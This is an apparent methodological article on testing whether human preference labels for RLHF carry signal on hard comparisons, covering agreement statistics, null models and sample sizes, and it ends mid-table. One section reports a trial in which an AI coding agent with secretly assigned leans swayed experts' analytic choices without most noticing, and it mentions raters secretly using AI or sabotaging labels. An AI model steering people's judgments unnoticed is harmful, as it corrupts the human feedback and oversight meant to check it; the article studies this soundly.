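# Testing whether human preference labels carry signal beyond chance on hard comparisons

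## What a preference label is, and three meanings of "better than chance"

A preference label records one human rater's choice of the better of two language model outputs for the same prompt. The prompt and its two outputs are called a comparison. AI developers use preference labels to evaluate models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many comparisons are easy because one output is plainly wrong or useless. On hard ones, raters may do little better than guess at random, and a dataset stores a guess in the same format as a considered judgment. Statistical tests can help separate the two, provided that whoever runs them first defines "better than chance".

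Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 natural language processing researchers to read descriptions of two ideas, such as two techniques for getting a language model past its safety training, and say which worked better on a set of benchmarks. Most had published on the topic they judged. They spent an average of nine minutes on each label and wrote down their reasons. Published experiments had already shown which idea worked better, so every comparison had a right answer. The majority vote of five experts was correct on 22 of 45 comparisons (48.9%). Yet individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so even random labels would score well above 50%. Still, a reader who saw only the agreement figure could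 easily think the labels were informative.

### From labels to a training signal

Preference labels affect the language model indirectly, through a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a procedure in which developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect labels on pairs of outputs, and fit a reward model to the labels. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single numerical score. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. This also trains the language model towards any errors the reward model has learned from the labels.

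The current method dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically answering in three to five seconds. They could also call two clips equally good or impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs.

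To connect scores with labels, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. Write d for the score of output A minus the score of output B. The model then gives

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The expression on the right is the logistic function. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. A gap of 3 predicts that 95% of labels will favour A, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 0.1 predicts 52.5%. When two outputs have close scores, the model therefore predicts a nearly even split of labels, even from careful raters.

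Fitting uses the same formula to estimate scores from labels. The loss on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. If a share p of raters prefer A, the average loss on that comparison is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, so the best score difference is d = log(p / (1 − p)). This difference is about 2.9 for a vote of 95 to 5, 0.08 for a vote of 52 to 48, and zero for an even split. Real reward models share what they learn across thousands of comparisons, most of which have few labels, but each label still pushes the scores in the same way.

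The formula has no term for why the raters split. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates raters with a sensitivity setting, β, which multiplies the score difference, d. A very large β gives a rater who always picks the higher-scoring option, and β = 0 gives one who chooses uniformly at random. Labels near 50% can therefore come from a d near zero, where there is almost nothing to detect, or from a β near zero, where the rater does not detect a real difference, and the labels on a single comparison are not enough to tell which.

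*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other simplifying assumptions in the model: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), one number per output determines them, and it makes no difference which rater answers. These assumptions often fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted share never rises above 95%, however lopsided the comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, which seems reasonable.

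### Three kinds of hard comparison

"Hard" covers at least three situations, and near-chance labels mean something different in each.

In a near tie, the two outputs are close in quality. Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers so similar in content that any choice between them will be noisy. Such pairs may become more common as models improve. In *AgentIdeaBench*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI critics score models' research ideas from 1 to 10, and when the models worked from fixed reading lists, the average scores of the eight strongest were within 0.39 points of one another. Labels that split near 50% on a near tie are roughly correct, since neither output is much better than the other. However, some rating scales have no middle option because they have an even number of steps, and developers commonly reduce whatever scale they used to "chosen" and "rejected" before training,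 so a rater with no real preference is recorded as having one.

Raters can also split because their values differ. For example, a user might ask for advice on a family dispute and get one answer that stresses duty to parents and another that stresses independence. Raters may see the difference clearly but weigh it differently. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording, differences of interpretation or plural values, and argues against dismissing it as measurement error. An even split in such cases describes the particular panel, and the share would change with different raters. Each label may carry a lot of information about the person who gave it, but pooling the labels removes that information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses voting theory to argue that a single score fitted to many people's comparisons depends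 on who was sampled and on the loss function used to combine the comparisons, and is not a neutral human preference.

The research ideas in Wen and colleagues' study are of the remaining kind, matters beyond the rater's expertise. One option is better, sometimes by a wide margin, but the raters cannot tell which. Near-chance labels then mean that the dataset never recorded which option is better. People who cannot judge the substance tend to judge something else, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that mathematical complexity often misled their experts on pairs where the more complex idea was the weaker one. A surface feature that predicts labels but isn't what raters were asked to judge is called a shortcut, and it can push accuracy below 50% while making the labels look consistent.

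A comparison can be hard in more than one way at once. Two medical answers might differ both in a technical detail that the rater cannot check and in how bluntly they deliver bad news. It is still useful to distinguish the kinds of difficulty because they have different remedies. An option to record a tie helps when the outputs are close, information about the raters helps when the choice is contested, and only better-informed raters or an outside check will help when the raters lack expertise.

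### Repeating, agreeing and being right

Three questions about a set of labels are easy to confuse: whether a rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again, whether different raters make the same choice, and whether the choice is right.

Researchers in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by human readers, distinguished these three meanings long ago. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, calls them stability, replicability and accuracy, and ranks them. Agreement between coders is stronger evidence than each coder's stability, because a coder's inconsistency also lowers agreement. Accuracy is stronger still, but measuring it requires a trusted standard, which coders seldom have, so he recommends agreement as the everyday measure. That advice is sensible for coding newspaper articles but less suited to hard comparisons, where the raters' competence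 is in doubt. Research on language data has largely done the same, and *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers routinely report agreement between annotators but rarely, if ever, an annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, as an invented example shows. Ten raters without statistical training compare two solutions to a probability puzzle. Solution A is fluent, confident and wrong, while solution B is terse and correct. All ten choose A, and all ten choose it again a month later. Their labels are perfectly consistent over time and between raters, but their accuracy is zero. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two observers can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Adding more raters of the same sort would not help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias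 in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly distinguish independent errors centred on the right answer, which average out as labels accumulate, from a systematic shift in one direction, which averaging cannot remove. They hypothesise that prolonged stress among raters causes such a shift, but have not yet tested this.

Suppose that ten raters compare a series of answers to the family dispute. Five always prefer the answer that stresses duty, five always prefer the one that stresses independence, and all ten make the same choices when shown the answers again. Only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree, or 44%, slightly below the 50% expected from coin flips. A test of agreement alone would find no signal, although every rater is entirely predictable. There may be no answer to whether the labels are "right" unless someone specifies whose values count.

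Raters can also split into camps over the meaning of a word. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses along a spectrum from no attitude at all to real preference. It points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both raters will give the same answers when asked again, so repeats cannot expose the misunderstanding. A clearer instruction would fix it, but would not resolve a real conflict of values.

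### What "no signal" would look like

A statistical test needs a null model, which is a precise description of how the labels would arise if they carried no signal of the kind being tested. Artstein and Poesio point out that nobody can say how much agreement between raters is due to chance without first modelling how they would behave if acting by chance alone. Each of the three questions needs its own null model.

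For repetition, the null model is that a rater's second label on a comparison is unrelated to their first, apart from fixed habits, which can produce matches by themselves. A rater who picks the left-hand output 80% of the time, whatever it contains, will match their own earlier label on 68% of repeats if the outputs keep their places (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For agreement, the null model is that one rater's label on a comparison doesn't help predict another's, once the tester has allowed for such habits. For accuracy, the null model is that labels are unrelated to the gold labels, which are answers established independently of the raters, such as by measuring an outcome. If a coin toss decides which output appears on the left, unrelated labels will be right half the time on average.

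Three standard quantities describe how the data compare with the null model. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the chance level as the one observed, if the null model were true. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. An effect size is the distance from chance in meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy.

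The experts in Wen and colleagues' study show why all three are needed. They got 22 of 45 comparisons right, as close to half as possible, so the p-value is 1. That does not establish that they were guessing. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%, which is compatible with pure guessing, modest skill, or a tendency to be misled. The same study's fine-tuned model got 29 of the 45 right, or 64.4%, but even this result has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 against guessing. With a very large sample, by contrast, the p-value can be tiny even when the advantage over chance is negligible. If 100,000 independent labels were right 51% of the time, the p-value would be far below one in a million, but a single label would be barely more reliable than a coin flip.

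The questions also require different data. A dataset with one label per comparison and no outside answers cannot address any of them directly.

| Question | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Does a rater repeat the judgment? | The same comparison shown to the same rater at least twice, with rater identities and the position of each output on record |
| Do raters agree? | Labels from two or more raters, working independently, on the same comparisons |
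| Are raters right? | Gold labels for the comparisons, from a source independent of the raters |

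## Choosing the comparisons, the raters and the sample size

A badly chosen set of comparisons can determine a study's result before any rater sees them. An easy mistake is to call a comparison hard because the raters disagreed about it, then use those same raters' labels to measure how well people judge hard comparisons. Researchers have to define hardness without using those labels.

### Defining hardness without circularity

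Suppose two raters are each right on 80% of comparisons and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 32% of the comparisons (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If a researcher keeps only those, exactly one rater is right on each, so their average accuracy on the selected set is exactly 50% and their agreement is zero. Selection alone has made their accuracy look no better than chance. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, a third rater of the same skill would still get 80% of the selected set right.

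Larger panels have the same problem. When an even number of raters, m, split evenly, each rater agrees with m/2 − 1 of the m − 1 others, so pairwise agreement (the probability that two raters give the same label) is (m − 2) / (2(m − 1)). That is zero for two raters, 33% for four and 44% for ten, always below the 50% expected from coin flips. Near splits have a similar effect, with a 3–2 vote giving 40%. Discarding split votes causes the opposite error. If a researcher keeps only the comparisons on which two raters agreed, the raters will show perfect agreement even if both guessed every time.

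One remedy is to have one panel select the comparisons and a different panel label them. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half of the comparisons and 65% of the time on the other half. If we select the comparisons on which two raters disagree, about 83% will come from the harder half. Those two raters will still score 50% on the selected set, but fresh raters will score about 70%, which is a fair measure of how people do on that set. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) follows this principle. It tests whether AI models can replace human judges in checking sentence pairs for a grammar benchmark, and it scores every checker against held-out human judges, reshuffling who is held out 1,000 times.

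AI models can also serve as the selecting panel at low cost. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a study of riddles from many cultures, found that people disagreed more often about whether an answer was correct when two AI judges disagreed about it. In the grammar study, however, AI checkers missed most of the problem pairs. On one benchmark they matched the held-out human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs they should have flagged, while a single human judge caught 47%. Overall agreement was high despite these misses because most pairs were easy. A set chosen by AI disagreement will probably contain many hard comparisons, but it may leave out those that are easy for models but hard for people.

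A known quality gap is a better basis for choosing hard comparisons, where one exists. If experiments have already measured how well two research ideas work, the comparisons can be ranked from near ties to clear wins by the difference in results, without relying on the raters. Researchers can then check whether accuracy rises with the gap, as it should if raters detect quality at all. Questions about contested values have no such gap, so the practical choice is a written rule about question type, such as "advice on family obligations", applied by someone who hasn't seen the labels.

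The results apply only to comparisons like those the selection rule picks. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven people rate 23 pairs of responses, 21 of them chosen because AI models disagreed about them. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40% to 100%. *JudgeProfile* notes that pairs chosen this way can show that the pattern occurs among people, but not how common it is. Having only two control pairs also limited what could be inferred. Mixing in a larger set of easy comparisons, without telling the raters, would help distinguish raters who cannot judge the hard ones from raters who are not paying attention. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* also warns that an evaluation may not carry over to real use if its raters or outputs differ from those the system will encounter.

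### Raters per comparison and overlap

If gold labels exist, one label per comparison is enough to estimate accuracy. Estimating agreement takes at least two labels on the same comparison, and it also depends on how the researcher assigns raters to comparisons. Overlap is the number of comparisons that two raters both labelled. Suppose 50 raters label 40 comparisons each, so that each of 1,000 comparisons gets two labels. There are 1,225 pairs of raters, so the average overlap is less than one comparison. That is too little to estimate how often two particular raters agree, but the researcher can still pool the 1,000 pairs of labels to estimate agreement across the project.

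*AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether an AI model can replace human annotators, supports pooling of this kind. In simulations, the test performed about equally well whether each annotator labelled one item, all of them, or some number in between. It needed more items when each item had few annotations, or when the labels had only two values, as preference labels usually do. Low overlap is therefore acceptable when testing whether raters agree as a group, provided there are enough comparisons.

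A study that compares individual raters should give all of them a common set of comparisons. Estimating two raters' agreement rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 shared comparisons. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates each rater's pattern of errors in scoring summaries, but when the panel had only one expert and one crowdworker, the two estimated patterns were barely distinguishable.

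The plan should also include hidden repeats, comparisons that return to the same rater later without notice.

### What the rater sees

The computer should separately randomise, for each rater, which output appears on the left. A habit of picking the left-hand output can make two raters agree, just as it can make one rater's repeats match. If both raters pick it 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of comparisons when they see the outputs in the same order, but on only 50% when each sees an independently randomised order. Randomising once per comparison and showing every rater the same order would not remove the false agreement.

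*Reliability without validity*, an audit of 21 AI judges over about 541,000 judgments, found that judges could be highly consistent on retesting and still have severe position bias. Human raters may have weaker biases, but a consistent bias can make their labels repeatable in the same way.

Raters should not know which model produced which output. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. To check an AI judge's scores independently, the study used human raters who were not told which model had helped produce each piece of work, how the study had presented that model to the participant, or what score the AI judge had given.

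Deciding whether to allow ties is harder. In a check on an AI judge, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) let people mark two answers as equally good, and they did so on 39 of 96 comparisons. On the other 57, their preference matched the AI judge's ranking 41 times, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 82%. If people had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin on those 39, the expected match would have been about 63%. Both figures are legitimate, but only the 63% describes a dataset of forced choices, because the 72% covers only the comparisons where people noticed a difference.

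A forced choice can capture information from raters who feel they are guessing, because they may still be right more often than chance. Researchers can keep that information by asking for a choice first and then asking whether the rater had a real preference. The second question should offer "these are about the same", "it depends what you mean by helpful" and "I don't know enough to say" as separate answers, because each points to a different kind of hard comparison. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations, so one rater may find more than one rating reasonable.

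### How many labels

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To tell an accuracy of p from 50% with a two-sided test, the number of independent labels required is approximately

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The denominator affects the required sample size most, because halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples it.

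| True accuracy | Independent labels needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

The 45 comparisons in Wen and colleagues' study of research ideas were enough to reliably detect an accuracy of about 70%. If the experts' majority vote were really right 60% of the time, a study of that size would detect a difference from chance only about a quarter of the time. Excluding ties further increases the number of comparisons needed. If 41% end in a tie, as in the check on the AI judge, 194 usable labels require about 327 comparisons.

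Several votes on one comparison are worth less than the same number of votes on different comparisons. If a comparison is misleading, it will mislead several raters at once. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of votes per comparison, and r is the correlation between the correctness of two votes on the same comparison. It is 0 if the two votes are right or wrong independently of each other, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The number of labels required is the table's figure multiplied by the design effect.

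If a study aims to detect 60% accuracy with five raters per comparison, and a pilot puts r at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The study then needs 194 × 2.2, or about 427 labels, which means 86 comparisons. If r were also 0.3 for Wen and colleagues' 45 comparisons with five experts each, their 225 votes would be worth about 102 independent ones. At that r, 45 comparisons would be worth no more than 150 independent labels (45 / 0.3), however many raters were added.

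Labels from the same person are also correlated, because some people are better judges than others. If 20 raters supply 50 labels each and the correlation within a rater is only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. For estimates about raters in general, the 1,000 labels are then equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

When measuring accuracy against gold labels, it is usually better to spend a fixed budget on more comparisons than on more votes per comparison. When measuring agreement, which doesn't require gold labels, more votes per comparison are better. Two independent raters who are each right 60% of the time will agree on only 52% of comparisons (0.6² + 0.4²). Detecting that 2-point excess over chance takes about 4,900 comparisons with two labels each, or 9,800 labels. Five raters give ten pairs per comparison, so about 520 comparisons, or 2,600 labels, are enough.

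Experts are often too scarce for samples of this size. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe an acute shortage of both experts and good human evaluations in modernising software written in old languages such as COBOL. A small study can still be worth running, but its report should state the smallest accuracy it could reliably have distinguished from chance. Otherwise readers may conclude that the labels carry no signal when there were too few labels to detect it.

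### When raters share a source of advice

All these calculations assume that raters work independently, apart from the correlations that the design effect allows for. Raters who work separately may still violate this assumption if they all consult the same AI model.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. It summarises a randomised trial of 50 causal inference practitioners, reported by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Each practitioner spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme, and then recommended either expanding or ending it.

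The analysis in Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, involved four methodological decisions, each with two defensible options: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two methods to use for comparing farms, whether to assess the full membership or only enrolled farms, and whether to weight farms by production. For each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each decision and on the final recommendation. The participants did not know this. The agent was instructed to argue honestly for its side and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

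Across the four decisions, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Switching the agent's lean from one option to the other changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, though 77% repeated its arguments.

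The trial tested data analysis, not preference labelling, and it had other limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says it used only one task, with synthetic data, and that the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had begun. The agent was also told to take a side, which a chatbot in ordinary use is not. But when the researchers ran an agent without that instruction, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

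That last figure matters most for rating projects. In the trial, a separate coin flip set the lean of each participant's agent, but raters who consult one ordinary model would mostly get the same lean. Suppose a model's advice on a set of comparisons is no better than a coin flip, every rater sees the same advice, and each independently follows it 86% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 76% of comparisons (0.86² + 0.14²), and the majority of a five-person panel will match the model on 98%, but both the individual raters and the majority will be only 50% accurate.

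A test of agreement would correctly reject the idea that these labels are unrelated coin flips, but the signal it detected would be the model's guess. Adding raters would only make the majority vote match that guess more often. In this example r is 0.52, so five votes are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Correcting for the design effect prevents overstating the sample size, but it cannot show why the votes are correlated, since raters who all see a real difference in quality also produce correlated votes. The correction also doesn't help if the model consistently favours something irrelevant, such as the longer output. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus.

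The advice may still be useful. IT之家 also reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. Good advice can raise accuracy even as it removes independence, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

Some paid raters do use AI, although their contracts forbid it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors working on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that contractors had been fired for using AI, and one contractor who admitted using it shared what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor, a company that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it strictly prohibits using language models to complete projects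 and removes anyone it catches. The report establishes that the problem exists, but its sources were anonymous and it gives no rate, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the data is affected.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Deliberately picking the worst output lowers accuracy more. If careful raters are right 70% of the time, replacing a tenth of their labels with random ones lowers overall accuracy to 68%. If equally skilled raters deliberately pick the worse output for that tenth instead, accuracy falls to 66%.

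Using several different models would not make the ratings fully independent. The two AI judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how well AI judges predict human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. It found that a majority vote of eight judges did worse than one small model trained on human preferences, and concluded that more AI judges do not necessarily provide more independent measurements.

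Asking raters whether they had help is unlikely to reveal whether they did. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it, while the students admitted it. Detection software may not be reliable either. One of the documents Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use it for that reason.

Researchers can run popular chatbots on the same comparisons and look for raters who match a chatbot far more often than they match other people, especially where gold labels show the chatbot to be wrong. A close match suggests that a rater used the chatbot but doesn't prove it, because people and models can rely on the same misleading shortcut. A stronger test is to have randomly chosen raters label some of the comparisons under supervision, without access to AI, while the other raters work as usual. If the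 supervised raters agree with each other much less but aren't much less accurate, shared AI advice probably produced some of the agreement among the others.

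## How much agreement random labels would produce, and what agreement says about accuracy

Two raters who toss coins will agree half the time, and some common agreement measures give them a much higher score. An agreement figure therefore means little without its chance level, which is its average value under the null model. Under stronger assumptions, agreement can also be used to estimate accuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers.

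### Four measures of agreement

If n raters label a comparison, with n_A choosing output A and n_B choosing output B, pairwise agreement on it is the share of pairs that made the same choice:

[n_A(n_A − 1) + n_B(n_B − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

A 4–1 vote gives 60%, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree. The average over all comparisons is the observed agreement, a.

Chance-corrected measures rescale a so that 0 is the chance level, c, and 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa both use the formula

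κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

but they calculate c differently. Cohen's kappa applies to two particular raters and uses each one's own habits. If rater 1 chooses A with frequency p₁ and rater 2 with frequency p₂, then c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels, so if a share p of all labels are A, then c = p² + (1 − p)².

The difference between Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa matters when raters have opposite habits. Suppose two raters see the outputs in the same order, and one picks the left-hand output 80% of the time while the other picks it 20% of the time, whatever the outputs contain. They will agree on 32% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa is 0, because the chance agreement calculated from each rater's separate rates is also 32%. Fleiss' kappa is −0.36, because the pooled labels are evenly split, which makes chance agreement 50%. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling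 when the question is whether other people would reproduce the labels, since different habits are one reason they might not. The two methods usually give similar results, such as 0.348 and 0.341 in Artstein and Poesio's example with 70% agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers mark ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. Six agreements out of ten are barely better than chance because zeros are so common. Fleiss' kappa, which lacks alpha's correction for small samples, would be 0.048. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026),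 a guide to these measures, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and no missing labels, but this is not quite right, since Cohen's kappa for this example is 0.091. Alpha pools the two observers' labels, so its formula is closer to that of Fleiss' kappa.

| Measure | Source of the chance level | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | None; the researcher must supply it | Always worth reporting alongside the others |
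| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own habits | Two particular raters who label the same comparisons |
| Fleiss' kappa | All labels pooled | The same number of labels on every comparison, from any raters |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All labels pooled, corrected for sample size | Uneven numbers of labels, small samples, or partial disagreements such as a tie against a choice |

### What moves the chance level

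In preference data, the names "A" and "B" are arbitrary, but the way a researcher assigns them can greatly change kappa. Suppose output A always comes from a newer model and is always better, and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters will agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²). Because 80% of the labels are A, the chance level is also 68%. Kappa is therefore 0, even though the labels are 80% accurate. If the researcher assigns the names at random on each comparison, the labels split evenly, the chance level falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.36.

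Kappa is 0 under the original names because the raters favour the newer model equally on every comparison, so one rater's label on a comparison doesn't help predict another rater's. Random names are the better choice for testing whether the labels beat coin flips.

Random names can hide a side preference, however. The two raters described earlier see the outputs in the same order and, without judging them, each pick the left-hand one 80% of the time. If the researcher records their choices as "left" and "right", kappa is correctly 0. With random names, it is 0.36.

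If the two responses in each comparison are named at random and there are no ties, the chance level is 50% and all the chance-corrected measures are approximately 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement rate. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI judges, reports that pairs of human annotators agreed on 72.1% of their picks, so the formula gives 0.44. The study's Fleiss' kappa is 0.421, which implies a chance level of about 52%. A slightly uneven split of labels would produce that level.

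Allowing ties adds a third category. Raters who choose uniformly at random among three categories agree a third of the time, as Artstein and Poesio point out, but real raters seldom use the categories equally often. If each rater marks a tie with probability t and otherwise picks one of the two responses at random, they agree with probability t² + (1 − t)²/2. This is 34% for t = 0.41, the tie rate in the check on an AI judge described earlier. If a tie against a choice counts as half an agreement, the chance level rises to 58%. Alpha can also give partial credit, but Artstein and Poesio warn that different weights produce different values from the same labels.

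Chance agreement is higher when most labels fall in one category. If 95% of labels do, two raters will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Artstein describes a search for gene renamings in a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 were relevant. Two annotators who marked 200 each, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text. The same problem arises in preference datasets when raters also answer questions such as "Is either answer unsafe?", to which the answer is usually no.

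Some researchers respond by changing how they calculate chance agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative, was 0.846. Both correspond to a raw agreement of about 88%, but the chance level is 79% under kappa and 21% under AC1, whose formula lowers it as the labels become more lopsided. AC1 is more stable when one answer is rare, but a high AC1 doesn't show that annotators can recognise the rare cases, which is mostly what kappa measures here.

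The right chance level depends on which of the raters' habits the tester wants to allow for. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for annotators who highlight passages of text, where random behaviour has no obvious definition. Its null model keeps the number and length of each annotator's highlights and randomises only their positions. The same approach suits preference labels, where the tester can keep each rater's rates of ties and left-hand choices and randomise the rest.

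### Why fixed cut-offs do not settle the question

Researchers often judge kappa against a fixed scale, though Artstein and Poesio consider the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) calls values between 0.4 and 0.6 "substantial" and anything over 0.6 "almost perfect", but describes its own 0.68 as "substantial". Krippendorff once cautiously allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67, but later treated 0.8 as a bare minimum.

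These scales are meant to show whether labels are reliable enough for some purpose, not whether they contain any signal. If two raters agree on eight of ten comparisons, kappa is 0.6, but two coin flippers would agree on at least eight about 5% of the time. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, have a kappa of only 0.04. Their labels would rate as unreliable on any of the usual scales, yet the majority vote of 101 such raters would be right about 98% of the time.

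Reliability also depends on whether it is measured for one annotator or for the panel's average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grades on a five-point scale was 0.571, which is below Krippendorff's standard. The reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.802, which counts as good under one common set of cut-offs. James describes a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with a comparison against repeated runs of the same task, which makes more sense for subjective judgments.

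Artstein and Poesio cite Cohen's remark that beating chance is trivial, because one usually expects much more of a measurement. That is fair for labelling parts of speech, but on hard comparisons, whether the labels beat chance may be the main thing in doubt.

### Agreement with the panel's majority

Majority agreement is how often a rater matches the majority of a panel. Its chance level is particularly misleading when the rater's own vote counts toward that majority.

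Suppose five people toss coins. There are 32 equally likely outcomes:

| Vote | Probability | Share of raters in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2/32 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 10/32 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 20/32 | 0.6 |

If five raters choose between two responses by flipping coins, the average share of raters in the majority is (2 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32 = 68.75%. The share can't fall below 60%, because at least three of the five always agree. For panels of three, seven and nine, the chance levels are 75%, 65.6% and 63.7%, so a small panel looks more consistent than a large one when neither has any skill.

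Leave-one-out agreement avoids this by comparing each rater with the majority of the others. If five raters label at random, the other four split 2–2 in 6 of 16 cases. Counting a split as half a match gives 50% agreement, the correct chance rate for two options. Counting splits as matches brings back the 68.75%, and counting them as failures gives 31.25%, so a study should state which rule it used.

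The experts in Wen and colleagues' study agreed more than they would have by chance, but by much less than their 75.1% agreement with their own panel's majority suggests. That figure amounts to 169 of 225 votes and is only 6.4 points above the chance level. Depending on how many of the 45 panel votes were unanimous, it corresponds to leave-one-out agreement of 56% to 68% and pairwise agreement of 55% to 63%.

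### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = p² + (1 − p)².

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 4p² − 4p + 1 = (2p − 1)².

If the raters do better than chance, their accuracy is p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, where a is their rate of agreement. Agreement of 63%, the figure that *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites from an earlier preference dataset, implies an accuracy of about 75%.

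| Pairwise agreement | Kappa, with evenly split labels | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
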